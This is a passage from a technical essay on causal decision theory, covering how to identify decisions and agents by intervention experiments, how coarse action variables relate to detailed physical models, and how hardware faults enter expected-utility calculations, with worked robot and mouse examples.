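4. If a terminal arrow runs from the rule of W to the rule of V, label V a decision and W a utility. All remaining variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

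An arrow from W's rule to V's rule has to pass two tests to be terminal. V's rule must still respond to W's rule after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else. V's rule must also stop responding to W's rule once V no longer affects anything. To stop a variable from affecting others, she changes the rules of the variables immediately downstream of it so that they ignore their causes, then gives the system time to adapt.

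The arrow from U's rule to D's rule passes both tests. U has no effects to remove, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese tends to be. If the experimenter then puts the mouse in the same square whatever it chooses, the response disappears because the mouse has no reason to adjust its choice. The arrow from X's rule to D's rule fails the first test. If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands, it no longer adapts to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. So D is the decision and U is the utility.

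X, the mouse's position, doesn't count as a decision, because step 1 holds the mouse's policy fixed while the cheese moves, and under that condition no arrow runs into X's rule. A mouse that always tries to go right ends up there in 75 percent of trials wherever the cheese is, because the cheese doesn't affect the ice. The mouse's position changes with the cheese only when the mouse can adapt its policy, in which case it ends up on the right in 75 percent of trials if the cheese is usually there and in 25 percent if the cheese is usually on the left.

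This also supports the common-sense answer in the case of the clinic that cancels one operation in five. If the operation became more valuable, the agent's rule for booking would change, but the clinic would still perform four out of five booked operations. The booking is therefore the decision, and CDT recommends booking.

The second test for terminal arrows excludes rules that respond for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximize predicted clicks. If its designers train the prediction on user data, the rule for predicted clicks changes whenever users start reacting differently to what they see. Predicted clicks affect nothing further in the graph, so removing their effects doesn't change this response. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the prediction doesn't count as a decision.

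### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Causal paths connect each agent's decisions and utilities into one group, which contains at least one of each and is separate from every other agent's group.
- Every agent responds optimally to any change in the rules.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, according to a fixed order.
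- Only decisions have rules with terminal arrows running into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof uses the last assumption to build a test that every decision passes. Suppose a decision has two values, 0 and 1, and a path to a utility. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1, and the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the rule for the utility, the agent chooses 0, so its policy has responded to the change. If she then cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies are equally good, and the fixed order for ties keeps the agent from switching arbitrarily.

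The fourth assumption rules out false positives by requiring that only decisions behave in the way the procedure detects. Without such strong assumptions, the procedure can still detect a decision as long as the model includes something that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and the experimenter can change what is best for the agent in a way it can respond to. But she may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

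Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and give two cases in which it fails. In one, a robot helps a human and both have the same utility variable, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other, one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's. The first agent can still benefit from a policy that changes how the second agent behaves, but the procedure labels the first agent's choice a chance variable.

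The second case matters for CDT because an experimenter who relies on the theorem has already assumed that the agents reason roughly as CDT recommends. The theorem assumes that each agent finds its best response while taking the other agents' rules as given. This excludes an agent that adopts a policy because others will respond to it, which is much like taking one box because of the predictor.

### The variables come first

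The procedure takes a list of variables and identifies which are decisions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this list. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If a model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, since the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits only the blueprint, and the utility if it omits only correctness.

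The same thing happens to the mouse. If the experimenter leaves out D, X's rule becomes how often the mouse ends up on the right, rather than how slippery the ice is. That frequency responds to the cheese, so X becomes the decision. Suppose the mouse can also stay where it is and eat a crumb worth 0.8. CDT recommends being on the right if X is the action node, because that is worth 0.9, but it recommends staying put if D is the action node, because going right is then worth only 0.7.

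Newcomb's problem is harder because the experiment's result depends on which variables are in the model and when the agent adapts. Suppose engineers redesign a robot's circuitry whenever the prizes change, and the circuitry then determines how the robot moves. If the model includes both circuitry and movement, the experiment identifies the circuitry as the decision, because a given circuit produces the same movement whatever the prizes are. CDT then recommends taking one box. If the model leaves out the circuitry, the experiment identifies the movement as the decision, and CDT recommends taking both. But if the robot itself reads the prizes after its circuitry is set and adjusts its movement, the movement depends on the prizes even with the circuitry held fixed, so it counts as a decision in either model.

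Kenton and colleagues advise that an experimenter should know how to measure and set each variable, that its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. This still leaves her free to describe a movement in more or less detail, and they accept that the level of detail may affect whether she finds any agents. The method finds the action node but not the options, because she has to supply the values of D herself. If she lists only left and right, no experiment will show that the mouse could have stayed still.

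In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) claim to discover agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from their 2022 abstract.

### Who could run the experiment?

A physical system doesn't come divided into variables and rules either. Ryan Carey raised this objection in a comment on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's forum post announcing the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

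Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the method needs this division, but replied that repeated choices supply it, because the rules are whatever stays the same from one round of choice to the next. Suppose a gambler pulls one of several levers, receives a reward, and then chooses again. What happened in the first round affects her policy in the second. Leaving the first round's lever and reward out of the graph and merging the rules for the two rounds produces an arrow from the rule for rewards to the gambler's policy.

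This works for the mouse, but many choices happen only once. Another reader of the *Discovering Agents* post objected that people and other agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event. Events within one round then affect the rules, so variables and rules are no longer clearly distinct. The same reader argued that a rule that nobody can intervene on, and that we know only through the variable it governs, is a product of the modeller's imagination.

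The number of experiments is also a problem. Kenton estimated in the comments that it grows with the square of the number of variables, though he hadn't considered it in detail. The number of pairs to test does grow that way, but in the worst case the experimenter has to test each pair under every setting of the remaining variables. With 20 variables of two values each, that is 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 settings for each pair. More efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions. Everitt replied that the experiment is valuable even if nobody runs it, because being able to run it in principle makes claims about agents more precise.

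An outside investigator can run some of these tests, especially on software in a simulation. They are much harder for a robot in the middle of a choice, which would have to fix its own policy while it changed the ice, then release the policy and wait for its behaviour to settle before deciding which way to go. The procedure also measures how a system responds once it has adapted well, whereas a robot that consults CDT is still working out how to respond. The robot could run the experiment in thought, by asking which of its rules would change if the cheese were elsewhere, but it would need an accurate model of itself. It is more practical for the robot's designer to run the tests and mark the action node in advance.

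### Systems that someone else adapted

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat still turns the device on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

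They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain rewards, in the same way. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it usually doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. Retraining would produce a different policy, so they count the whole training process as the agent. They admit that including a system's creation may seem inconvenient, but consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Everitt applied this to Carey's examples. He sees a spinal reflex as the result of a "decision" by evolution, because evolution in a different environment would have given humans different reflexes. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning them, but said his ideas were only half-developed.

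This leaves a gap for someone applying CDT. The experiment can show that the thermostat's switching is a decision when the system includes the designers, but the designers made that decision years before the room got cold, and the thermostat itself has nothing to deliberate about.

Controlling how long the system has to adapt can narrow the gap. In the follow-up post *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They suggest intervening on rules at different timescales to measure how fast a system adapts. If the experimenter allows only a minute, the person still responds but evolution doesn't. This separates adaptation by the agent from adaptation by its makers fairly well, if the agent notices the change in that time. MacDermott and colleagues also say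 that language models can learn some things from a prompt, so a model whose training has ended may still adapt to what a user tells it.

### Later work

Several later papers use the definition but not the experiment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency". *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reverses the problem by starting with a known decision variable. It proves that the causal graph of the variables upstream of an agent's utility can almost always be recovered from the agent's best policies under enough different interventions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as something that yields a policy for every intervention on its environment, but the decisions in its diagrams are also already labelled.

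Another line of work doesn't require waiting for the policy to adapt. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a decision by how well one can predict it by assuming that it optimises a given utility. The score is zero if the decision has no causal influence on that utility. A frozen policy can score highly because its behaviour may fit a goal well, but the score doesn't show whether the policy would adapt or whether training merely made it fit. The measure also requires someone to specify the decision variable. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses another mouse example to criticise such measures, in which the mouse may or may not have the goal of eating cheese, and doubts that the conceptual ambiguities are easy to resolve.

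*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes this dependence on the choice of variables as its thesis. Kenton expected that describing a system in less detail would usually not change whether it contains an agent, but could change how many agents there are and which variables are decisions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond developed some of the mathematics for comparing such descriptions. They require a coarse model to predict the same results as a detailed one, both when nobody interferes and after matching interventions on the rules.

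They apply this to a learning system with two parts, which Kenton and colleagues had also studied. An actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward of each action. In a detailed model, the experiment finds two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its utility. A coarser model without the critic has one agent, which maximises the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is a valid summary of the detailed one, so an investigator can correctly report either one decision variable or two.

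Under a looser definition, every variable could qualify as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that any variable behaves optimally if its utility is constant, because every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes between some circumstances. They also partly support Kenton's expectation by proving that a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed rules behind it responds to anything, as long as the coarse model preserves all differences in the variable's direct causes.

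A simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens tested whether treating each country as a single agent could predict how much it would pollute. When the median voter decided, this method reduced the prediction error by 89 percent compared with assuming that pollution stayed at its usual level. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9 percent. An investigator can therefore test whether a group acts like one agent, but must still provide the detailed variables, the coarse variables and the correspondence between them.

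## Actions made of many physical parts

When a robot turns left, thousands of transistors switch and several motors draw current. A causal graph for CDT usually represents all of this as one variable, with values such as "left" and "right". This treats the action as atomic, meaning that it has no parts. An action is composite if a detailed model represents it by many variables. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that CDT can always find the best option if it treats composite actions as atomic.

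Their reasons are that an accurate model contains transistors or neurons but no basic "action", that an agent running on several machines has a blurry boundary, and that a single node discards information about parts whose side effects may matter. They still accept that an atomic node may be "a fine computational expedient for practical decision making".

Having parts proves little about actions by itself, because temperature has parts too. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that a litre of ideal gas contains about 10²² particles, yet physicists can predict what heating it will do from its temperature and pressure. Ruling out variables with parts would rule out most causal graphs outside particle physics. Actions may be special because the agent's parts are in the same world as the things it cares about. Demski and Garrabrant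 note that this is why an embedded agent like Emmy can't treat herself as an indivisible atom. For instance, her thinking could warm up the room.

### The agent that overheats

Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation, but they don't work through the case. Suppose a robot can follow plan A, worth 10, or plan B, worth 8. Working out plan A takes so much computation that it creates a 0.3 chance of an emergency shutdown, which means a loss of 10. Plan B needs hardly any computation and creates no risk of shutdown.

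In the causal graph, arrows run from the computation to the robot's output and from the computation to heat, which can cause a shutdown. If the action node is the output, the intervention cuts the arrow from the computation and leaves the probability of a shutdown unchanged. Let s be the robot's credence in a shutdown. The scores are then

costly plan: 10 − 10s

cheap plan: 8 − 10s

The costly plan scores 2 more than the cheap plan for every value of s. If the action node is the computation, the cheap plan scores higher, with 8 against 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 for the costly plan.

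This shows that the node's position matters, but not that the node must have parts. The computation is also a single variable here, with the values "heavy" and "light", and the graph needs an arrow from it to heat but no nodes for transistors. Soares and Fallenstein find it plausible that graphical models could capture such cases, although they don't think it is obvious how.

The right node to intervene on depends on when the robot chooses. Once it has worked out the compute-heavy plan, discarding that plan won't cool the processor, so the risk is 0.3 either way. The compute-heavy plan then scores 7 and the compute-light plan 5, so the robot should carry out the compute-heavy one. Before it starts the computation, it can still avoid the risk, and the compute-light plan is better by 8 to 7. Intervening on the output leads to the wrong choice only if the robot uses it for this earlier decision,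 because it would then be treating the finished plan as available without the computation.

Unlike intervening on the robot's "innards", moving the node upstream to the computation does not commit the robot to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The node represents this morning's run of the program, which has no effect on what last night's scan of the circuitry found.

### An agent in two halves

Suppose an agent runs on two machines, each of which controls one button. The agent gains 10 if both machines press, loses 5 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. The left machine applies CDT with its own button as the action node, and treats the right machine's press as an independent event with probability 0.2. Pressing then scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2. Not pressing scores 0.2 × (−5) = −1, because the right machine might press alone. So the left machine doesn't press. If the right machine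 reasons the same way, the agent gets 0, although it could have had 10. Each machine presses only if its credence that the other will press is above 0.25.

Pearl's method allows the agent to compare combinations instead. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, define a multi-node intervention as one that replaces the rules of several variables at once. If A₁ and A₂ are the two buttons, the causal value of a combination is

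U(a₁, a₂) = Σₒ P(o | do(A₁ = a₁, A₂ = a₂), x) · u(o)

Pressing both buttons scores 10, pressing neither scores 0 and pressing only one scores −5, so the agent presses both. CDT therefore doesn't need a single action node, although Soares and Fallenstein describe it as if it did.

However, the formula doesn't specify which variables belong inside the do( ). If the machines belonged to two different people, the same graph and payoffs would describe a game in which neither player could choose for both, and each would have to guess what the other will do. Kenton and colleagues' experiment for finding agents doesn't distinguish these cases, because it assigns all decisions with a shared utility to one agent.

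A better test is whether a single decision causes both presses. If one program sends a command to both machines, the agent can set the buttons jointly, and intervening on the command gives the same result. If the connection is unreliable, setting both buttons overstates the agent's control. Suppose the program runs on the left machine and its command reaches the right machine with probability q. Deciding to press both then scores 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5, which is better than pressing neither only if q > 1/3.

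Two copies of an agent are a more controversial case. Soares and Fallenstein recommend supposing that every instance of a decision process selects the same action, which in effect sets both copies' actions jointly, like the two buttons. But no signal passes between the copies' decisions, so a follower of orthodox CDT will intervene only on her own action.

In principle, joint interventions could replace atomic action nodes. The agent would set every part it controls, much as Koon treats options as combinations of atomic movements. But a robot with ten motors and 256 settings for each has about 10²⁴ combinations, which is too many to evaluate one by one, so it has to group them under descriptions such as "turn left".

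### When setting a variable is ambiguous

Grouping can leave it unclear what an intervention would do. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a simplified example about cholesterol. In the example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers don't know this and measure only the total. Each kind can be low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one of them is high. The table gives the probability of heart disease for each combination in two versions of the example.

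| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium has no single effect. A diet that raises only HDL leads to a 0.1 probability of heart disease, and one that raises only LDL leads to a probability of 0.8. HDL is high in 20 percent of the population and LDL, independently, in 40 percent, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 0.48. Setting the total to medium could therefore greatly lower or greatly raise a patient's risk. Rubenstein and colleagues report that real experiments on total cholesterol produced conflicting results of this kind.

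Spirtes and Scheines consider giving the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total, or saying that the effect is unknown. Giving just one of the possible values would be misleading, but a randomised trial of a single diet would produce only one, and nothing in the trial would reveal the problem. Observational data don't help either. Among people with a medium total, the rate of heart disease is about 0.61, but this rate depends on how they usually come to have that total, and a new diet might produce that total differently.

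In the second version, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whichever kind is high, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease, which HDL causes in both versions with probability 0.9 if it is high and 0.2 if it is low. In the second version, then, total cholesterol can be an action variable for someone who cares only about heart disease, but not for someone who also wants to avoid the other disease.

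### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Researchers in causal abstraction study when a coarse causal model can stand in for a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) states the usual condition, which is that the two models must be consistent. This means that the result is always the same whether one intervenes on the detailed model and then summarises the outcome in coarse terms, or translates the intervention into coarse terms and applies it to the coarse model.

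Rubenstein and colleagues had put this condition into a formula in 2017. Let i be an intervention on the detailed model and ω(i) its coarse counterpart, and let τ be the rule that translates detailed states into coarse ones. Then, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

In the first cholesterol example, raising only HDL and raising only LDL both translate into setting the total to medium. The coarse model can assign only one probability of heart disease to that intervention, so it can't match both 0.1 and 0.8. In the second example it can assign 0.3 and match both, as long as it leaves out the other disease. (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same kind of condition to say when a physical system implements a computation.)

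Whether a coarse model agrees with a detailed one depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group and records only who wins. It agrees with the detailed model about the effects of the advertisements. But if someone could also force the third voter to vote yes, this would have no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because it changes only part of a group's total.

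Beckers and Halpern also show that the 2017 condition is too easy to satisfy when few interventions are allowed. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other. They therefore require the rule for translating states to also determine how interventions translate. They expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful kind in practice. A constructive abstraction sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, turns each cluster into one coarse variable and drops any variables left over. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction.

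### Is "the agent turns left" a sound action variable?

A robot has two wheels, each of which can run at any speed from 0 to 10. It turns left whenever the right wheel is faster than the left. A charger is to its left and a staircase is ahead. If the left wheel runs at 0 and the right at 4, the robot moves forward slowly as it turns and always reaches the charger, which is worth 10. If they run at 6 and 10, it turns at the same rate but moves forward four times as fast. It then reaches the charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise falls down the stairs, which is worth −40, so turning at these speeds is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15. Staying put is worth 3.

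Here "the robot turns left" is as ambiguous as total cholesterol. A slow turn is better than staying put and a fast turn is much worse, so no single score for "left" can be right for both. "Left" becomes a sound action variable if every combination of wheel speeds the robot could use to turn left gives the same probabilities of the outcomes it cares about. For instance, if its controller always turns left with wheel speeds of 0 and 4, then "left" is sound and scores 10, even though other speeds would have sent the robot down the stairs.

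If the robot can choose its speed, its designer should split "left" into "left slowly" and "left fast". If the controller sets the speed according to the battery charge, which the robot can't change in time, the better action variable is the command to turn left, because giving the command has a definite effect even though the speed is uncertain. If the controller would turn fast with probability 0.2, the command scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 5, so the robot should turn. If the probability is 0.4, the command scores 0 and the robot should stay put. These probabilities must describe what the controller would do with the command now. Past left turns may have been slow because the battery was low, just as the rate of 0.61 reflected the usual causes of a medium total.

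Coarse variables can also share parts. The robot's rate of turn is the difference between its wheel speeds and its forward speed is their average, so it can turn at the maximum rate of 10 only while moving forward at 5. A designer who treats turning and forward speed as independent actions will list options the robot doesn't have. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example, in which one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a grid and another counts those in the left half. Because the halves overlap, one can set the counts only together.

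Actions also take time. Suppose both wheels are still and the robot starts the right wheel, which turns it left. If it then starts the left wheel at the same speed, it goes straight. In the detailed model the second step adds to the first, but in the coarse model "straight" replaces "left". Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such mismatches by requiring that adding to a detailed intervention never undo what its coarse counterpart set. The designer can meet this requirement by counting only complete settings of both wheels as turning left or going straight.

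The definition of an action also should not depend on its predicted result. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar tries it, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an experiment as an intervention on B alone only when the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a circular rule, no experiment could refute any causal model that fits the observational data. A robot would make the same mistake if it counted only turns that reached the charger as left turns. No fall would then count as a left turn, and "left" would always score 10. Fording the creek looked safe for Hedden's hiker for the same reason, since a hiker who drowns on the way across has not forded the creek.

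The designer can avoid this by specifying in advance which wheel speeds count as a left turn. But Jørgensen and colleagues show that every non-circular rule must lack at least one of four properties that seem desirable.

Causal abstraction can be used to test a proposed action variable, but it doesn't determine the agent's options. Beckers and Halpern suggest that the allowed interventions might be those on variables "under our control". We have to know which wheel speeds the robot can choose, or its controller can produce, before we can check whether "left" is a sound abstraction.

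### When an approximate action is good enough

Few coarse variables meet the condition exactly, and arguably they don't need to. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern point out in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) that nearly all scientific models are approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for controlling them. They also cite a coarse model of how winds over the Pacific affect sea temperatures. It identified El Niño as one of its states but predicted the detailed outcomes only roughly. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise remark that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one.

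Several researchers have proposed ways to measure the inaccuracy. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), for example, an abstraction error of zero means that the coarse model is consistent with the detailed one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes deriving an error measure from this consistency requirement.

For decisions, the relevant error is the error in expected utility. If the coarse model's score for each option is within ε of the true value, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If its top two scores differ by more than 2ε, the option it ranks highest is the best one. In the overheating example, a model that leaves out heat gives the riskier plan a score of 10 instead of 7, so ε is 3. The plans' scores differ by only 2, which is less than 2ε = 6, so the correct ranking isn't guaranteed, and the model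 ranks them wrongly. If a shutdown lowered utility by 1 instead of 10, the error would be only 0.3 and leaving out heat would be harmless. It would also be harmless if both plans ran the same risk, because both scores would be too high by 3 and their order would be correct.

A coarse model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad choice, especially if the agent searches through many options. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 sequences of movements using a model that is exactly right about 999 of them but scores the remaining one 20 points too high. The average error is only 0.02 points, but the robot will choose the overrated sequence unless another is more than 20 points better. The evolved circuit that worked as a radio shows that a search can exploit physical details that a simple model of the circuit would omit. Testing the model on ordinary movements would not protect the robot,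 because the search may select an unusual one.

Soares and Fallenstein could also object that the practical reply doesn't answer their question, since they want a definition of the best action and not an easy way to find a good one. But a detailed model can define the best action as the combination of settings, among those the agent can produce, that scores highest under a joint intervention. A coarse action variable is good enough if it leads the agent to that combination or one nearly as good. The definition still relies on a list of what the agent can produce, which Soares and Fallenstein took as given.

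An agent usually can't calculate how far its coarse model is from the detailed one, because it doesn't have the detailed one. Demski and Garrabrant note that limited processing power forces agents to rely mostly on their less accurate models and to decide when to switch to a more accurate one. Models at different levels may contradict each other, either harmlessly because they are approximations or because one of them is seriously wrong. A robot can partly check its coarse model by turning left at several speeds, somewhere without stairs, and comparing the results. If it always turns at the same speed, it can't learn whether speed matters, even from a thousand successful turns.

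## Hardware faults before and after the action

A robot with a well-chosen action variable can still fail to do what it chose, because a gear slips or a stray particle flips a bit in its memory. A hardware fault is a physical event that makes an agent's output or movement differ from what its decision process would have produced. CDT has no special rule for faults. If a fault is downstream of the action node, its probability and the harm it would do count towards each option's score. If it is upstream, intervening on the action cuts the fault's influence on it, so supposing that the agent takes an option doesn't change the probability of the fault.

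The same hardware fault can come before or after the action, depending on which event counts as the action. Suppose a robot's program writes a number into a register, a particle strikes the register and changes the number, and the motor then turns the wrong way. The fault is downstream of the action node if the action is the program's result, and upstream if the action is the motor's movement.

### The plank

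Suppose a robot can cross a plank over a drop or stay where it is. Crossing is worth 100, staying is worth 60 and falling is worth −1,000. When the robot commands its legs to cross, it reaches the other side 95 percent of the time. Otherwise an ankle joint locks and the robot falls.

If the action is "crosses", it scores 100, because a robot that crosses hasn't fallen, and CDT recommends crossing. The joint is upstream of this node, so setting the node to "crosses" overrides the joint's effect on it. If the action is "commands crossing", the joint is downstream and can still fail after the command. The score is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45, and CDT recommends staying.

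Hedden's hiker makes the same mistake when she counts fording the creek as an option. The mistake doesn't depend on the fault being rare. If the joint locked half the time, "crosses" would still score 100, while commanding the legs to cross would score −450. When the action node is the command, a command that succeeds with probability p scores 1,100p − 1,000, which is better than staying only if p is above about 0.964. If an engineer raised the joint's reliability to 97 percent, the robot should command its legs to cross.

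This supports putting the node at the robot's command, just as in the mouse experiment it belonged at the mouse's choice rather than its position on the icy floor. But some faults occur before the command and affect it.

### An agent that does better only when damaged

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. They use the case against EDT and give no figures. Suppose the better act is worth 10, the worse act is worth 5, and the agent has a 0.001 chance of being damaged, in which case it needs a repair that subtracts 20 from the payoff. The agent always takes the better act if it is damaged and the worse act otherwise.

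Under EDT, the better act is conclusive evidence of damage, so it scores 10 − 20 = −10. The worse act is conclusive evidence of no damage, so it scores 5, and EDT recommends it. Under CDT, the intervention cuts the arrow from the damage to the act, so the chance of damage stays at 0.001 for both acts. The better act scores 10 − 0.001 × 20 = 9.98 and the worse act scores 5 − 0.001 × 20 = 4.98, so CDT recommends the better act.

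An agent that is certain of its own act can't condition on any other act, because the others have probability zero. Here both conditional probabilities are defined, but Soares and Fallenstein object that they include "spurious correlations" about what could actually make the agent take each act.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar case, the Cosmic Ray Problem, in which an agent can take 1 dollar or 100 dollars. Very rarely, a ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns of this she has to pay 1,000 dollars for a hospital check-up. If a follower of EDT believes that she almost always takes the 1 dollar, then taking 100 dollars is a sign that a ray has hit her, and she expects to lose 900 dollars. So she takes the 1 dollar, which confirms her belief. If she had started out believing that she almost always takes the 100 dollars, taking 1 dollar would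 have been the sign of a ray, and she would have taken the 100. A follower of CDT takes the 100 dollars whatever anyone tells her about her record, and doing so makes false any claim that she takes it only when a ray has hit her.

EDT recommends the better act if the agent has a little doubt that she will choose badly. In the version with repairs, suppose an undamaged agent takes the better act 1% of the time. The probability of damage given the better act is then 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 0.09, and the better act scores about 8.2. EDT recommends it whenever the undamaged agent's chance of taking it is above roughly 0.003. A defender of EDT can therefore say that the case requires an agent who is unreasonably sure that she will choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein consider fixing the zero probabilities by adding uncertainty about one's own act, but find this unsatisfactory.

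### When to ignore what an act reveals

CDT discards real evidence here, since the better act is by assumption a perfect sign of damage. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified EDT, offers a test for when such evidence misleads. The agent holds fixed, as a hypothesis, a feature that matters to it and is correlated with its acts but causally independent of them. Damage qualifies, as long as independence means that the acts have no effect on it. If the agent is damaged, the better act leaves it with −10 and the worse with −15. If it is undamaged, they leave it with 10 and 5. The better act yields 5 more in both cases, so EDT's advice to avoid it was misleading.

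Lewis's sum gives the same result, with "damaged" and "undamaged" as the dependency hypotheses. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for formulating CDT with causal models and suggests that fixing them leads more or less back to the theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Both forms of CDT leave the probability of damage unchanged, so they give the same verdict on the damaged agent. If the agent is damaged, it needs a repair whichever act it takes, and taking the worse act would only keep it from finding out.

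A CDT agent ignores the evidence an act would give about its hardware only while comparing its options. Once it has acted, it can use the act as evidence, like any other fact. If it finds that it has taken the better act, and has good reason to think that it does so only when damaged, it should pay for the repair.

Evidence that arrives before the choice can also change which act the agent should take, because the agent conditions on its observations before it intervenes. Suppose damage would also weaken the robot's gripper, so that the better act would be worth −50 to a damaged robot, before subtracting the repair cost of 20. With a 0.001 chance of damage, the better act still scores 9.92 and the worse act 4.98. But if an error log raises the chance of damage to 0.3, the robot should take the worse act, which scores 5 − 6 = −1, while the better act scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) − 0.3 × 20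 = −14.

It is harder to say what a robot should do if it notices, before acting, that it is inclined towards the better act. If the inclination comes from correctly comparing payoffs of 10 and 5, damage isn't needed to explain it. But if the robot has compared the same payoffs a thousand times and always leaned the other way, the inclination gives it evidence of damage before it acts. Checking the calculation again may not help, since the particle could have damaged the part of the program that does the checking.

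### A particle cannot change an algorithm

It is hard to say whether a particle strike comes before or after the action of Salamon's agent, which intervenes on the output of its algorithm. A reader of her essay *Decision theory* asked how such an agent could allow for hardware that occasionally computes something other than the intended algorithm. A particle can change what the machine does, but it can't change an abstract algorithm.

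Another reader replied that such errors would be too rare to matter to someone predicting the agent, who would do best to predict its usual choice. The first reader answered that a decision theory should at least be able to represent the possibility, just as people can consider that they may have brain damage. The second reader also pointed out that every node in Pearl's graphs has an implicit extra cause for unknown influences. These causes are independent of one another, so the model already includes a fault that affects only the agent's output. A fault needs its own node only if it affects several things at once.

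That is enough for a particle that strikes after the program has finished, because the error is then downstream of the algorithm's output and the machine just fails to carry out the result. The first reader meant a particle that strikes halfway through and causes the machine to run a different algorithm. He proposed an extra node, a "selector", between the hardware and the output. The selector takes in the state of the hardware and the set of all possible algorithms and determines which algorithm the machine runs, so a particle can influence the selector without changing the algorithms.

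The difficulty is deciding where to intervene. The second reader objected that setting the selector would cut the arrows into it and so break the connection with the predictor, when preserving that connection was the reason for intervening on the algorithm. The first reader concluded that the agent would have to intervene without knowing which node it was intervening on. It could try the intervention at each candidate node and weight each result by the probability that that node was the right one.

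To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor works through the robot's original algorithm without error, but a particle may since have made the robot run another one, in which case its choice doesn't affect the opaque box. The calculation is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma against a machine that may run the same algorithm. One-boxing is better as long as the robot's credence that it still runs the original is above 0.001, so a small chance of corruption doesn't change the choice. The proposal lets the agent represent the fault only if someone can list the algorithms that a damaged machine might be running and say which of them the predictor has modelled. This is the problem of deciding which computation a machine runs, and it is harder after damage because nobody designed the resulting algorithm.

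### Three pilots

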